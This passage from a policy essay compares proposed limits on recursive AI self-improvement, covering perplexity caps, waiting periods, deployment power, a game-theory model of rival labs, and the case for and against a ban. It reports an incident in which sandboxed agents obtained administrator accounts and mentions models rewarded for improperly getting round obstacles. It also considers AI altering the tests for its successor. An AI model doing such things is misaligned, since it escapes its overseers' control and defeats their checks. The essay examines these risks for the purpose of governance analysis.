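Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. One is that every laboratory tests on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. Davidmanheim adds that the companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token for the first model, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the word is two tokens for the second, the same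 total is averaged over both, which gives 0.69. The second model's score looks far better, although both models predicted the word equally well. Testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total by the number of characters would fix both problems.

Kaplan's other main objection, which is more damaging, is that perplexity leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its predictor and do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face attack lends that worry some support, since OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles improperly.

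Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the objection counts against a limit on perplexity alone. A second limit on tested capability would help, though someone would again have to choose which skills to count. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, but Kaplan's suggests that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.

### A limit on speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more concerned with pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 and quoted by 张, he writes that AI has progressed faster since about the summer. He warns that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control them.

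He then called for a "speed limit" in a second essay on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for breakthrough models.

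A waiting period starts when a company finishes training a model, an event that leaves plenty of records, so nobody has to decide whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It also lengthens the time between generations, which has to keep shrinking for an explosion in the mathematical sense. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the cycle. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would add nearly half, and a 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however good the models became.

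The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A company could also improve its scaffold, or release a series of small updates and deny that any of them was a new model. The rule gives people time to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't identify dangerous models itself, so it is useful only if somebody spends that time testing.

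### Power instead of capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important question is how much power a system has to change the world around it, rather than how capable it is. People decide most of that power when they deploy the system. A very capable model that can only suggest a drug dose has less power than a simple program that controls the pump delivering it.

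They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and safety rules slow adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. They would therefore rely on familiar methods of control, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions it needs. They would rather make society resilient than try to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

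Knight Capital supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Its trading software had almost no intelligence but a great deal of power, and a limit on unapproved orders would have contained the damage. The Hugging Face attack fits their view less well. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, but they obtained administrator accounts they weren't meant to have. So a capable model can gain power without anyone deciding to deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better sandboxes were the right remedy, and the many warnings OpenAI missed give that answer some support. Still, a line drawn at deployment comes late for a model used mainly inside the company to build its successor.

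They clarified the limits of their thesis in a November 2025 joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has automated research leading to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, though they still disagreed about how likely it was. To watch for one, governments would need some way to observe work inside laboratories.

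| Line | Tracks danger? | Can people observe it? | Spares ordinary software? | Leaves time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three properties | Well for agents, badly for biological tools | Computing power, yes; autonomy, only by inspecting the scaffold | Yes | Some, because rules begin before all three properties meet |
| Five levels | Partly; they measure independence more than harm | Only inside the company | Yes | Yes, if level 3 is enforceable |
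| Perplexity limit | Roughly, among models with similar later training | Yes, with a shared test | Yes | Perhaps months at the 2026 pace |
| Waiting period | No | Yes, from company records | Yes | It creates the time |
| Power at deployment | Well for accidents in use | Yes, case by case | Mostly | Little for models used only inside a laboratory |

### Why a working group could not agree

Another option is to ask experts to list the conditions for going ahead. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, took part in a working group that tried this in October 2026, at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the group's task as listing specific, achievable conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list, while the others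 spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet.

They produced many very different conditions. Some required fewer weaknesses in computer security, and others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for the world. One condition was that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke.

The group had trouble partly because it wasn't sure whether the term applied if people still did some of the steps, or if they only supplied hardware and approved the AI's proposals. Conitzer doubts that such approval would mean much. He compares it to a judge's bail decision after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI about its more capable successor.

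He thinks the deeper reason was that people had different outcomes in mind. If self-improvement doesn't simply fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels:

1. **A stronger version of present AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but reaches the physical world only through existing connections.
2. **AI that acts in the physical world by itself.** It might run and build robot factories, but people can still follow its reasoning.
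3. **AI that people can't understand at all.** It thinks about the world in ways we can't grasp, so even if it wanted our opinion, we couldn't give a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better computer security is a sensible precaution at the first level but nearly irrelevant at the third. Human approval of major changes, the last gate in the Chinese scheme, works at the second level but becomes meaningless at the third. Someone who expects only the first level and someone who fears the third could therefore agree on all the facts about current AI and still want different thresholds. Conitzer isn't sure anybody has thought hard about which level is likely, and he would want that clarified before anyone starts.

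### The two-player game

Companies often say that they must go ahead because their rivals will. Conitzer examines this with a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it. Each start also causes expected damage r to both players. Your payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
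| **You hold back** | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting changes your payoff by 1 − r. The result depends on r:

- **r = 1/4.** Starting gains you 3/4 either way. Both players start and get 1/2 each, which is better than nothing.
- **r = 3/4.** Starting still gains you 1/4 either way, so both players start. Each ends up with −1/2, although both would have had 0 by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
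- **r = 3/2.** Starting costs you 1/2 either way, so neither player starts, even without an agreement.

The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore occurs only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If the danger is any greater, a selfish player has enough reason to hold back.

But the risks may not add together. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster, whoever starts it, or never does. A second start then adds no danger, and the payoff when both start is 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. With r = 3/2, you get −1/2 by starting, whatever the rival does. Holding back is better if the rival holds back, because it gives you 0, but worse if the rival starts, because it gives you −3/2. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to start, though both starting is much worse for everyone.

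Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if he lived there alone. But if one is lighting candles, the house will burn down regardless, so the other might as well enjoy some candlelight too. Conitzer thinks people who have always lit small candles could drift into this absurd position by habit, and that AI companies may be doing the same.

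The truth probably lies between the two versions, as Conitzer says. Suppose the second start adds half as much damage as the first. Then both players gain from starting if r is below 2/3, and they face a Prisoner's Dilemma if it is between 2/3 and 1. There are two stable outcomes if r is between 1 and 2, and neither player starts if it is above 2.

The distinction affects what an agreement has to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 3/4, a player who cheats while the other holds back gains 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be worth more than 1/2 to deter cheating. In the flammable house, nobody gains by cheating alone, so each player only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than 1/r. That threshold is two-thirds when r is 3/2 but only 10% when r is 10,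 so players who think the danger is extreme need little reassurance.

The weak point is that the players may disagree about r. A company that puts it at 3/4 will want to cheat on a rival that puts it at 10. The game also leaves out the advantage a rival might gain by starting alone, which would matter a lot to a government worried about military power.

### The case for a simple ban

A ban on autonomous self-improvement would give rival governments a single commitment to make. Conitzer notes that there may be no single moment of decision, but that people could create one by defining a red line. Graded schemes leave room for argument at every step. Anthropic and METR have already spent months on whether a factor of 1.97 is meaningfully below 2, even though they were cooperating. Rival governments would have far more reason to dispute a score.

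The companies also already agree, at least in words, on something close to a ban. 张 quotes an OpenAI statement from September that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened yet and that nobody should pursue it unless they can do it safely. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wants laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic's main condition is that developers have a way to confirm that the others have stopped. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, it would mainly change which laboratory was in front.

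A ban might also be easier to police than it first appears. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. It also takes staff, some of whom speak out. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every breach if most of the parties thought breaking the ban would endanger them too.

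A graded system needs officials who can set and update many technical standards. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball doubts that "bureaucrats sitting around a table" could improve on what the laboratories do now, and thinks they would probably make safety worse. He would leave the details to the laboratories and require more transparency. His argument applies to official standards in general, but it counts more against a system with five levels and four gates than against a single prohibition.

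### The case against it

The word "autonomous" makes this line hard to draw. In late November, according to 凤凰网, the head of Google DeepMind said that Google had recursive self-improvement working internally, with one generation of AI helping to design, build and test the next. Nobody has recursive self-improvement by OpenAI's stricter description. A company could comply with a ban based on that description by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

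A broader definition would cover people who pose no danger. Conitzer asked an ordinary commercial AI to train the largest language model it could, and then to improve it. The AI did both with almost no guidance. The resulting model was small and far less capable than the one that built it, but the experiment included most of the steps in the forbidden process. A ban broad enough to be hard to evade would probably cover his experiment, and one that exempted small models would again depend on computing power.

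Breaches would also be harder to detect than the size of a data centre suggests. Inspectors outside the building can see that chips are running, but not whether they are serving customers, running safety tests or training new models. According to Scientific American, the scale of the infrastructure complicates monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Scaffold changes would be even harder to detect, because they need far less computing power than training. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls what Anthropic wants an unprecedented form of arms control, perhaps imperative but difficult to achieve. It would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count.

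These objections are strong against a ban that relies on the word "autonomous", but weaker against one that names particular acts. Rivals could agree that, without a named person's approval, no AI system may start a training run above a certain size or change the tests that decide whether its successor is acceptable. Inspectors inside the laboratories could check for both acts by examining permissions and unalterable logs. The rivals would need to lower the size limit regularly, and a tired or intimidated employee could still approve everything. But a company that broke the rule would have to falsify records in front of its own engineers, which is riskier than arguing about a definition.
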